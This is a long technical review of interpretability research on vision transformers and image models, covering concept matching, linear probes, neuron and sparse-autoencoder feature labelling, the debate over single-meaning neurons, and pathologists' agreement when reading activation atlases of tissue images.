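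One-to-one matching gives nearly every concept a partner, even when no suitable one exists. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses the same alignment score to compare versions of a language model from successive stages of training, but leaves a concept unmatched if every possible partner is too distant. More concepts stayed unmatched at layer 15 than at layer 14, and the remaining pairs made less sense. For example, one pair matched a concept for the beginnings of names with a concept for equality signs. Leaving distant concepts unmatched would also suit the late layers of image models, where concepts differ most.

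A concept can also be present in a second model without being one of its clusters. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) therefore use regression in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. For each class, they split one model's activations into ten concepts and record how strongly each appears in every image patch. They then try to predict those strengths from the second model's activations, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. A high correlation between the predicted and actual strengths means that the second model contains information about the concept. In their example, both models represent the sky background, but one represents a blue jay's tail poorly.

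As a control, they first predict each concept from the model it came from, since even that prediction is imperfect. They also substitute the second model's predicted concept strengths into the first model and check whether its classifications change, which shows whether a difference matters to the output.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that being able to translate between two representations does not reliably give concepts that match one to one. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tries to make them match by training one shared list of features for three models. Of the shared features, 38% had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a feature from a separately trained autoencoder for a supervised ViT, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. These shares are higher than for random vectors, but in each comparison most shared features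 had no close counterpart.

### How many patches of a concept stand out

Clustering can't reveal how much of a known concept a layer misses. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, using images in which people had marked objects and materials. For a concept such as "car", they found a direction in activation space, for example the one that best separates car patches from others, and scored each patch by its dot product with that direction. They set a threshold that only 2% of patches from car-free images exceed, then calculated the share of car patches above it, which would be about 2% for a useless direction.

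Their main results come from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a language model that also accepts images. On a data set of surfaces and materials, the share rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle ones, at an average of about 40%. Even at the best depth, most patches of a concept scored no higher than many unrelated patches, yet most images containing a concept had at least one patch above the threshold. With depth, a minority of patches moves far away from the rest, rather than all scores shifting upward. The authors call these patches SuperActivators. They report a similar pattern for CLIP's ViT-L/14, which is closer to the models in atlas research.

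They explain the pattern with a simplified model of an attention head that both reads and writes the concept's direction. If $s_i$ is the score of patch $i$, the head updates it to

$$s_i' = s_i+\lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}},$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the strengths of reading and writing. A patch with a high score pays more attention to other high-scoring patches, so it receives a larger boost. Take ten patches, eight with a score of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, and set $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. After one step the scores are 0.30, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the lowest and middle scores has grown from 1 to 1.27, and the gap between the two highest from 1 to 1.39.

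In this simplified setting, every gap provably grows, and gaps at the top grow faster as long as the attention-weighted scores have a longer upper tail than lower tail. After many steps, attention concentrates on the extreme patches and the ratios among the high scores approach 1. The theory describes how an existing imbalance grows but doesn't explain where it comes from. Heads of this type did turn up for every concept studied, and disabling them shrank the gap between the strongest patches and the rest more than disabling random heads did.

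The tail is useful for detecting whether an image contains a concept. The paper compares five ways of scoring an image from its tokens, each at its best layer, with asking the language model directly whether the concept is present. It uses the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the highest-scoring patch gave 0.83, the direct question 0.69, the average over all tokens 0.67, and the class token 0.57. A random token and the last token scored lower than all of these. The highest-scoring patch was also best on both other collections of natural images. Detection worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of a concept's patches exceeded the threshold, except with sparse autoencoder features, which gave similar results over a wide range of thresholds, perhaps because their training already suppresses weak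 activations.

An atlas of patch tokens would be sensitive to this imbalance. Suppose unrelated patches' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the 98th-percentile threshold is about 2.05. If 40% of a concept's patches score 4 and the other 60% score 0, their average is 1.6, below the threshold. The average of a cell containing all these patches would lean toward the concept, but less strongly than the clearest patches do. The cell's picture could then emphasise something else the patches share, such as a background colour.

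A real grid would probably spread a concept's patches across several cells. If the strong patches land together, their cell may show the concept clearly, while the weak ones fall into cells that mostly show other things. The atlas would then show the concept accurately but make it look rarer than it is. Goldberg and colleagues averaged tokens within an image, not within a cell, so their detection results don't show whether this happens. Their findings are relevant to the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, which averages 16 patches before clustering. A single strong patch loses most of its effect in that average, so concepts that depend on a few strong patches could easily end up as noise.

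The weak result for class tokens comes from scenes with many objects, so it is less worrying for the colorectal atlas, whose images each have a single tissue label.

### Linear probes at every layer

In the most common labelled test, researchers train a linear classifier on each layer. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, did this with the class token of an 86-million-parameter ViT trained on ImageNet-21k, using 11 sets of labelled images. Accuracy was highest at the end of the network when they first fine-tuned the whole model on the same set of images. Without fine-tuning, accuracy on images very different from the model's training data peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

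This partly resolves a disagreement in earlier work, some of which tested only on ImageNet and concluded that the last layer is best for most vision transformers. However, the team had no direct measure of how unfamiliar the images were. They ordered the data sets by accuracy after fine-tuning, which makes it hard to tell unfamiliar images from those that are difficult for other reasons, such as noise.

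They also compared eight reading points inside each block. The table gives the accuracy in percent for three of them, each at its best layer:

| Images | Block output | Inside the MLP, after the nonlinear step | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 92.1 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered contrast | 78.0 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 59.8 | 63.4 | 58.0 |

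The MLP's wide middle layer, where each token has 3,072 numbers, gave the best results on seven of the 11 data sets, mostly those with unfamiliar or corrupted images. Ghiasi and colleagues had also found this layer the most readable when they optimised images. The MLP's final output, before the model adds it to the running vector, gave the worst results on eight data sets.

That last result affects how studies can be compared. Vielhaben and colleagues write that they took activations from the last MLP layer of each block. If they read these before the residual addition, they clustered the vectors from which class information is hardest to extract, and those vectors are less likely to be similar between neighbouring layers. Gustav and colleagues used the block output for UNI, so a break at a particular depth in one study need not appear at the same depth in the other.

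A layer's separability also changes during training. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the layers of a small vision transformer as it learned. In versions with 4, 8 and 12 blocks, accuracy in early layers first rose and then fell, while in convolutional networks it rose throughout. The paper suggests that the transformer's early layers may change because they have to learn to attend locally. Low class separability in an early layer of a finished model may therefore result from training, rather than show that the layer learned little.

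### When clusters and labels disagree

In both clustering and labelled tests, information about objects becomes easier to extract somewhere between the early and middle layers, and class structure is strong near the end for familiar images. The results differ more on how suddenly class structure appears.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares the two directly, although in a convolutional network, ResNet152. At each layer it records the accuracy of a linear probe and the adjusted Rand index, which measures the chance-corrected agreement between clusters and labels. For the simple distinction between animals and objects, probe accuracy reached its maximum around layer 124 and stayed there, but the adjusted Rand index could still show changes in how later layers arranged the groups.

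The earlier example of two tissue classes shows how a steady change can appear gradual with one method and sudden with the other. Suppose the classes differ in only one of 768 numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and each layer moves their averages 2 units further apart. The other 767 numbers are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear probe is right about 98% of the time after one layer and makes almost no errors after two.

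Noise, however, makes the squared distance between random activations vary by about 78. The class difference adds 4 to that distance after one layer, 64 after four and 256 after eight. A method that depends on overall distances will find little at first and then two clear groups within a few layers. The supervised model's jump between layers 9 and 10 might therefore be where a gradually growing difference became large enough to dominate the distances. A linear probe on the same vectors at every layer would help settle this.

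Disagreement can also come from labels that are too narrow. At layer 6, the concept maps were orderly but did not follow ImageNet's categories, so a score based on class labels would miss most of that order. Labels for object locations can reveal some of it. *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) used k-means to divide each image's patch activations from the last block of a small DINO model into five groups. In 61% to 63% of images from three collections, the overlap between one group and a labelled object's box was more than half of their combined area. Segments based mainly on colour reached this threshold in 38.5% to 46% of images.

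These figures are based on whichever segment best fitted the known box, so they measure how often a suitable cluster exists, not how often someone without labels would pick it. They still suggest that clusters of late patch tokens often follow the outlines of objects in a model trained without labels. The same clusters could score poorly on a test of class labels if they separated objects from backgrounds but not one kind of object from another.

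## Specialisation across layers: what neurons and features respond to

Carter and colleagues compared atlases of several InceptionV1 layers by eye. Early layers showed mostly textures, middle layers showed parts that many classes share, such as foliage and water, and late layers showed things close to whole objects. Some patterns also merged in deeper layers. Sand and water have separate cells in mixed4c, both supporting the class "sandbar", but appear together in a single cell in mixed5b.

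A vision transformer could in principle represent whole objects from the first block, whereas a convolutional network has to start with local detail. To find out whether vision transformers do this, researchers have labelled thousands of neurons and sparse autoencoder features, some automatically and some by hand.

### Labelling neurons with CLIP

Dorszewski and colleagues chose the best-fitting word for each neuron of four ViT-Base models: a supervised one, DINOv2, CLIP and an MAE. They used 113,305 probe images, 50,000 from ImageNet's validation set and the rest from Broden, a collection in which people have labelled visual concepts.

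Their tool, CLIP-Dissect, first uses CLIP to estimate the probability $p(c\mid D)$ that word $c$ fits image $D$. It then finds the set $B_k$ of images that activate neuron $k$ most strongly and gives each word the score

$$\sum_{D}\log\big[1+p(D\in B_k)\,(p(c\mid D)-1)\big]-\lambda\log p(c).$$

An image that certainly belongs to the set adds $\log p(c\mid D)$, and an image that certainly doesn't belong adds $\log 1 = 0$. Images whose membership is uncertain count partially. The last term penalises words that fit almost any image.

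Suppose exactly two images are certain to belong to a neuron's set. "Green" fits them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5 (product 0.2), and "photo" fits each with probability 0.5 (product 0.25). Over all images, the probability is 0.1 for "green" and 0.5 for "photo". With $\lambda=1$, "green" scores log 0.2 − log 0.1 = 0.69, and "photo" scores log 0.25 − log 0.5 = −0.69. The neuron is therefore labelled "green", although "photo" fits its images slightly better.

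The best-scoring word can still be wrong. In a user study by the tool's developers, about 55% to 80% of the labels fitted. The developers suggested ignoring neurons whose best score is below 0.16. Dorszewski and colleagues instead kept the neurons that scored above their layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768 in each layer. If the error rate from the user study applied to 320 neurons, 64 to 144 labels per layer would be wrong, though removing low-scoring neurons should reduce that number.

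This cutoff keeps a similar number of neurons in every layer, almost regardless of how good the labels are. The study therefore can't show whether neurons are easier to interpret at some depths than at others, as the paper acknowledges.

### From colours to objects

In early layers, the remaining neurons had fewer than 100 different labels. This number rose steadily and roughly doubled by the late layers, except in DINOv2, where it fell slightly at first and jumped in the last layer. In the first layer of the supervised model, 19 neurons had the label "green". In late layers, most labels applied to only one or two neurons.

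Colours were the largest category of neuron labels in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in early and middle layers, and objects and organisms dominated the late ones. A ResNet50 showed the same order. The share of neurons in each category also depended on how the model was trained. About a quarter of CLIP's late neurons had labels for activities, such as golf or cooking, probably because captions often mention them. In the MAE's middle layers, almost half of the neurons had labels for textures and materials.

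The counts depend partly on the vocabulary. The labels that passed the cutoff included 45 colour words but 449 words for objects and machines. Neurons that respond to green in different positions or textures would all be labelled "green", while neurons that respond to violins and telescopes would get different labels. Early layers may therefore be more varied than the counts suggest.

A second measurement avoids this problem because it uses no words. A separate network, trained on human ratings of how complex images look, scored the five images that activated each neuron most. Average complexity rose with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again in the last.

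The team also fine-tuned the supervised model, DINOv2 and CLIP to recognise either 200 bird species or eight types of blood cell. After fine-tuning, the late layers had fewer distinct labels on average. In the models trained on blood cells, more neurons had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for organisms, objects and activities. In the models trained on birds, colour labels also became more common, but labels in the category that includes birds increased only slightly.

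DINOv2's neuron categories hardly changed after training on bird images, yet it was the most accurate of the three models, at 87% compared with 84% and 80%. A model can evidently do well on a new task without its neurons becoming much more specialised. The probe images seem to have been the same everyday photographs throughout, so a neuron that had become sensitive to cell nuclei might have been labelled only "purple" or "dotted". Labelling UNI's neurons by this method would require tissue images and pathology terms.

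### Features annotated by hand

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used human annotators instead of CLIP and a word list to label features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. For each token, the autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest feature values and set the rest to zero. The team annotated 200 features in each of 11 layers per model (numbered 0 to 10), for a total of 6,600.

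For each feature, the researchers looked at the images that activated it most, the patches responsible, and the class it was most active for. They grouped similar features and checked each other's descriptions. Across the layers, the features again progressed overall from colours and lines to object parts and objects.

Showing the patches made a large difference in early layers, where features that seemed meaningless in whole images turned out to have a clear pattern. One feature in layer 0 detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid and not split across several patches. In layer 5, by contrast, a feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

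Some of these features would be hard to find with a word list. The second layer of the supervised model contains curve detectors that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. Other features respond to particular rows, columns or patches, whatever the image shows. The annotators could not concisely describe some features, even though the patches that activated them most strongly clearly had something in common.

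In a separate test, the authors rated whether each of 640 visualisations per layer was interpretable ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), without knowing which showed autoencoder features and which showed neurons. Sixteen people from outside the field did a similar test. Both groups found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers, where features often represented abstract things, such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

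The amount of information probably doesn't fully explain the dip. Deeper layers generally needed a larger dictionary or more active features per token to reach the same reconstruction error, and only the last two layers reversed this trend. Some late layers were therefore easier to interpret than the middle layers even though they were harder to compress.

### Readable atlases from hard-to-read layers

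Carter and colleagues discuss a middle layer most, and Gustav and colleagues usually used layer 14 of 24. If features are hardest to interpret in the middle of a model, atlases of those layers might also be hard to read.

However, a rater judges one feature at a time, while an atlas cell averages whole activations that each contain many features. Suppose a cell averages five activations, each containing the forehead feature at strength 3 and a different abstract feature at strength 3. The average contains the forehead feature at 3 and each abstract feature at only 0.6. The cell's picture will mostly show a forehead, although five of the six features are hard to name.

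In general, a middle-layer atlas can be readable because averaging hides much of what is difficult about the layer. An abstract feature shared by all the averaged activations would remain, however, and might make the picture puzzling. Because averaging can hide so much, a readable atlas is weak evidence that the layer's features are simple, and low ratings for single features are weak evidence that the atlas will be hard to read.

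The readers' tasks also differ. Kim and colleagues' raters had to identify a pattern that explained one feature, while a pathologist can recognise a tumour in a generated picture without knowing which features produced it. The autoencoders covered all tokens of models for everyday photographs, whereas the UNI atlases use only the class token of a model for tissue. To find out whether the two kinds of readability are correlated, someone would have to show the same readers single features and atlas cells from the same layers.

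The ratings may be unreliable, because people can think they understand a feature when they don't. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoder features from the final representations of six vision transformers. The 377 people in the analysis saw a generated picture for a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they thought it would be active in a new photograph, with scores scaled so that 50 was chance and 100 was perfect. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

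The median click score was 86 for a supervised ViT-Base and 71 for DINOv2, the lowest of the six models. Participants also agreed least in their descriptions of DINOv2's features. Yet people were most confident about DINOv2, with a score of 3.68 compared with 3.61 for the supervised model. UNI was trained with the DINOv2 method, so confident readings of its features also deserve some caution. Colin and colleagues did not test middle layers. A click test at every depth would show whether the dip that Kim and colleagues found is real.

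Comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks have a similar problem. In a common test, participants see example images for a neuron and choose which of two new images activates it more. An earlier study had reported 83% correct answers for ResNet-50 and 80% for a ViT. Colin and colleagues repeated the test with the strongly activating examples replaced by uninformative ones. Chance would give 50%, but participants scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 54% for the ViT, partly because they could rule out the wrong answer. Measured from those baselines, the ViT's neurons score slightly higher, with a gain of 26 percentage points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

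### What else a late layer contains

The labels suggest that late layers represent mostly objects and organisms, but this depends on what researchers look for. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for the output tokens of a DINOv2 ViT-Base, with eight concepts active per token. They required each concept to be a weighted average of real activations, though in practice they used 128,000 k-means centres in place of the activations. The dictionary reproduced more than 88% of the variance.

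They then checked which concepts linear readouts used for three tasks. The readout for classifying ImageNet photographs used a broad range of concepts. For segmentation, which assigns every part of an image to an object or surface, the 50 most important concepts were all active along borders. The readout for estimating depth used perspective lines, shadows, and transitions between finely and coarsely textured areas. These sets overlapped only weakly, so one layer can specialise in several things.

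Classification also relied on what the team calls "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active across the image except on the object and disappear when the researchers mask it. A patch of grass beside a rabbit can apparently indicate that a rabbit is elsewhere in the image. The team also considers another interpretation, that evidence for the object is simply spread over the surrounding patches.

Attention can pass information between patches, which makes the labels of a patch-token atlas harder to interpret. When a cell that shows grass supports the class "rabbit", the model may be using grass as evidence for rabbits, or attention may already have passed information about the rabbit to those grass patches. Masking the rabbit and measuring the same patches again would distinguish the two.

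The dictionary did not fully fit the assumption that concepts are sparse, nearly independent directions. A few position concepts were weakly active almost everywhere, and some pairs of concepts pointed in opposite directions, like two ends of a scale. Fel, Wang and colleagues therefore propose, as a working hypothesis, that a token is a sum of several mixtures. One mixture might be 80% rabbit and 20% cat, and another 90% brown and 10% white. Under this hypothesis, a concept is expressed as closeness to a landmark such as "rabbit". This closeness has a maximum, unlike activation along a direction.

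If this hypothesis is right, the average of an atlas cell is always a possible token, because averaging mixtures gives another mixture. A cell of rabbits and cats would average to something half rabbit and half cat, which is a possible token even if no photograph produces it. The hypothesis would also be a reason to prefer squared distance over the 2019 objective, which rewards exaggerated activations that may not be possible tokens.

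Attention heads also become specialised at different depths. In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) examined the 72 heads of a small DINOv2 model. They recorded each head's largest attention weight from the class token to any patch for each of 50,000 photographs, then grouped heads whose values rose and fell on the same photographs.

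When the heads were divided into two groups, most heads in layers 0 to 7 fell into one and most heads in the last four layers into the other. But some heads in those last layers resembled early heads more than they resembled their neighbours. One was in the final layer, and the team found a similar head in the final layer of the larger ViT-Base. Describing a head by one number per photograph is crude, since two heads could peak on the same photographs while attending to different things. Still, a late layer may combine object-level processing with operations more typical of early layers, which a single label such as "objects" hides.

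### One neuron or many

Activation atlases, autoencoders and clusters all assume that combinations of neurons are better units of analysis than single neurons. In language models, some of the best-known evidence for this comes from Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The researchers had a language model explain 100 random autoencoder features and 100 random neurons, then use each explanation to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly more accurate for features. When they inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

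In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It revisits the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, which Cammarata had helped to make a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle.

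This explanation also makes predictions about images other than the original ones. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that round shapes inhibit the neuron, and notes a 30 October revision clarifying that it still detects cats and cars.

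The essay also covers language models. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes the proposed cause, "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

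Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI had explained only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The 1.7% and 70% figures come from the same model, but they still differ in the tools used and in what counts as an explanation.

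Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "iy" neuron's responses, for example, share a history, but someone who knew only that it detects "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself". A shared origin is less useful for predicting what a neuron does than a shared property such as a V shape.

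The disagreement may also come from looking at different parts of a neuron's activation range. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons in a language model, also split by sign, with the features of transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably less so when judged by samples from the whole range. Their weaker activations formed several coherent groups. CLIP-Dissect uses only the images that activate a neuron most, so the labels of Dorszewski and colleagues probably describe each neuron where it is easiest to interpret.

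In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, though sparse activity does not guarantee a simple meaning.

Even if most neurons have one meaning, a layer can still represent an object through a combination of them. A V-shape neuron doesn't distinguish a cat from a car, but together with neurons for fur or metal it could. Nanda similarly argues, in the context of safety, that understanding single neurons does not guarantee a complete picture of what they do in combination. Neurons with one meaning would weaken one motive for the 2019 atlases, which was that single neurons made no sense, but atlases would still be useful for showing which combinations occur when the model processes real images.

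### Which numbers count as neurons

In the debate about language models, a neuron is one of the numbers inside an MLP, after the nonlinear function. A ViT-Base has 3,072 of these per block. The studies of image models mostly examine other numbers. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the 768 numbers the MLP outputs. Kim and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, so their "raw neurons" were presumably its 768 entries.

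One mathematical reason to expect clearer meanings inside the MLP is that the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, the simplest such function sets negative numbers to zero, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again.

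Single entries of the vectors in the residual stream have some special meaning in practice, although the model's structure suggests they should have none. Rotating every vector and adjusting the weights that read from and write to the stream would leave the model's computation unchanged, apart from details of the normalisation. A March 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* provisionally attributes the special meaning to the optimiser used in training, which rescales its updates separately for each entry.

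This limits what the DINOv2 dictionary can contribute to the debate. Fel, Wang and colleagues measured how concentrated each concept $v$ is on a few of the $d=768$ entries with the Hoyer score,

$$H(v)=\frac{\sqrt d-\lVert v\rVert_1/\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

A concept that uses a single entry scores 1, one that uses all entries equally scores 0, and a random direction scores about 0.21. The concepts scored far below 1, so they are spread over many entries. But these are entries of the output tokens, and we would expect concepts to be spread over them even if every neuron inside the MLPs had a single clear meaning. The same caveat applies to Kim and colleagues' blind ratings and to their finding that circuits made of features explain the model's output better than circuits made of neurons.

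Ghiasi and colleagues obtained readable pictures from neurons inside the MLP in all 12 blocks of a ViT, but these pictures show only what activates each neuron most. Labelling the same 3,072 neurons per block with images from their whole range of activation would more fairly test whether Cammarata's argument extends to vision transformers.

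## What expert readers see in the generated images

A picture with a low optimisation loss matches its target activation, but a person may still recognise nothing in it. Gustav and colleagues therefore had four pathologists, one of them board-certified, independently assign each picture one class from a list or mark it as uncertain. The paper credits several of its authors with examining the images, so the pathologists were probably familiar with the project.

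The expert readers labelled atlas cells, real tissue images and class visualisations. Like an atlas cell, a class visualisation starts from noise, but the optimiser raises the classifier's score for one class as far as it can instead of matching an average activation. The correct label is that class. The nine colorectal classes were fat, background, debris, lymphocytes, mucus, smooth muscle, normal colon lining, tumour, and stroma, the connective tissue around a tumour.

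### Agreement beyond chance

Four readers form six pairs. If three readers call a picture muscle and the fourth calls it stroma, three of the six pairs agree, so the agreement on that picture is 0.5. The observed agreement is the average of this value over all pictures.

Readers who labelled at random would also agree sometimes. Suppose 30% of all labels are "tumour", 20% are "muscle", and the other seven classes share the remaining half equally. Two labels drawn at random then match with probability

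$$P_e = 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 7\times(0.5/7)^2 \approx 0.17 .$$

Fleiss' kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with this chance level. If $P_o$ is 0.65, then

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.65-0.17}{1-0.17}\approx 0.58 ,$$

so the readers achieved 58% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the readers use the labels. If 80% of the labels were "tumour" and the other eight classes had 2.5% each, chance agreement would be about 0.645. The same observed agreement of 0.65 would then give a kappa of about 0.01.

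Kappa also doesn't measure whether the readers are right. Four pathologists would agree perfectly if they all mislabeled every muscle image as stroma. Gustav and colleagues therefore also report accuracy, along with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar agreement measure that can handle missing labels.

### Nine kinds of tissue

For the nine tissue classes, kappa was 0.75 for real images, 0.58 for atlas cells and 0.31 for class visualisations. The pathologists disagreed even about some real images, for example over whether they showed mucus or stroma.

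Several class visualisations remained easy to identify. Fat appeared as large empty bubbles with thin walls, lymphocytes as densely packed small nuclei, and tumour as crowded, irregular glands. The pathologists had most trouble telling stroma from smooth muscle. Both stain pink and contain long, spindle-shaped cells, and they differ mainly in whether the pink material is collagen or bundles of muscle. Gustav and colleagues think this resemblance explains the confusion. But the pathologists distinguished muscle well on real images, so the class visualisations must have lost some of the detail that sets it apart.

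Atlas cells may have done better because their targets are averages of real activations. A class visualisation has no such target, so the optimiser can keep exaggerating whatever raises the score. The two sets of pictures also contain different mixtures of tissue. The number of atlas cells for each tissue depends on how much of the t-SNE map that tissue covers, so if fat and lymphocytes cover a large area, the atlas contains more easy pictures. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for the pictures' difficulty.

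### Up to eleven kinds of cancer

The cancer atlases cover sets of five, eight and eleven cancer types. Five of the eleven are adenocarcinomas (cancers of gland-forming tissue) from the breast, colon, rectum, lung and prostate. The study reports agreement both with every type labeled separately and with all adenocarcinomas merged into one label.

Merging the adenocarcinoma labels raised kappa from 0.59 to 0.82 for the five-type set and from 0.11 to 0.37 for the eleven-type set. With merged labels, kappa for the eight-type set was 0.30. The paper's abstract contrasts 0.82 with 0.11, but these figures differ in both the set of cancers and the labels.

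The merged scores don't fall steadily as types are added. The five-type and eight-type sets both have four labels after merging, yet their kappas are 0.82 and 0.30. The difference is probably due in part to which cancers remain. In the five-type set, readers had to distinguish adenocarcinoma from lymphoma, sarcoma and melanoma, which are not carcinomas. In the eight-type set, the alternatives were two kidney carcinomas and a squamous carcinoma of the lung, which look more like adenocarcinomas.

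The slight rise in kappa from eight cancer types to eleven may be due to chance correction. Adenocarcinomas make up five of the eight types, so readers would often agree by chance if they chose that label often. The table shows what the kappas would imply if the readers had used each label in proportion to the number of cancer types it covers.

| Cancer types | Labels after merging | Reported kappa | Assumed chance agreement | Implied observed agreement |
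|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 7 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Under this assumption, observed agreement does fall steadily, and the eight-type set scores below the eleven-type set only because its chance level is higher. Using the readers' actual label proportions would give a more exact answer.

For the unmerged eleven-type set, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24, about twice the kappa of 0.11. The difference may come from how the two measures treat "uncertain" labels. Either value means the readers mostly disagreed about which cancer a picture showed.

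### Ambiguous tissue or ambiguous pictures

Gustav and colleagues conclude that separability in the atlas closely tracked expert agreement on real images, and that overlap therefore reflects real diagnostic difficulty. If they are right, an atlas could be used to identify difficult diagnoses without expert readers.

Testing this conclusion requires a measure of separability that doesn't depend on the readers, and the study reports none for the atlases. Its assessment of separability relies on the coloured t-SNE maps, which can exaggerate gaps, and on the readers' labels. If low agreement on atlas cells counts as low separability, part of the conclusion is true by definition. There are also only three settings to compare, since the study gives agreement on real images for the tissue classes, the eleven cancer types, and the cancer types after merging.

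Linear classifiers on top of UNI, the closest thing to an independent measure, were 82% accurate for five cancer types, 85% for eight and 86% for eleven. The readers' agreement on unmerged labels, by contrast, fell from 0.59 for the five-type set to 0.11 for the eleven-type set. UNI's final layer evidently separates most of the eleven types, so the images contain enough information to tell them apart.

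This doesn't refute the paper's conclusion. The atlases show layer 14, and later blocks may do much of the separating. The classifier may also use information that pathologists ignore. The cancer images had no colour normalisation, so differences in staining between hospitals could help the classifier if some hospitals contributed mostly one type of cancer.

Adenocarcinomas of the colon and the rectum fit the conclusion well. They look very similar under the microscope, and merging them raised the readers' kappa on the five-type set from 0.59 to 0.82. The classifier seems to have had trouble telling them apart too. If it recognised the other three types perfectly and guessed between these two, its accuracy with equal class sizes would be 3/5 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 80%, close to the reported 82%.

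Other confusions fit less well. Readers labelled some class visualisations of lymphoma as sarcoma, and some of breast cancer as clear cell kidney cancer. The paper describes lymphoma as sheets of large lymphoid cells and sarcoma as bundles of spindle-shaped cells. If experts confuse these two in a picture, the picture has probably lost information that real tissue contains. Atlas pictures may lose less, but they also scored below real images in the tissue task.

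The tissue and cancer atlases are also hard to compare because they were made differently. Only the tissue images were colour-normalised, and the tissue atlas has a 10 by 10 grid while the cancer atlases have 20 by 20. A finer grid averages fewer images per cell, which may make the pictures clearer, but it also gives rare and atypical patterns their own cells, so it could raise or lower agreement. These differences can't explain the gaps between the three cancer atlases, which share settings.

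A stronger test would compare all 55 pairs of the eleven cancer types. For each pair, researchers could measure how often readers confuse real images, how often they confuse atlas cells, and how well a linear classifier separates the two types at layer 14. If the tissue is ambiguous, the same pairs should be difficult in all three measurements. If readers can tell a pair's real images apart and the classifier can separate the two types, but readers confuse the atlas cells, the averaging or the image generation is causing the confusion. Having readers label the real images closest to each cell's average would distinguish between those two causes.

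### Automatic substitutes for readers

Pathologists' time is expensive, so Gustav and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could assign the same labels. The simplest method uses attribution to label each cell with the class whose score its activations support most. In the tissue atlas, these labels agreed with the pathologists' labels about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other, and each tissue covered a similar share of the map under both sets of labels.

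Attribution depends only on the original activations and the classifier's gradients, not on the generated pictures. The agreement therefore suggests that the tissue pictures show roughly what the activations represent in the classifier. Attribution still doesn't test picture quality, because a cell's attribution would be the same if its picture were noise.

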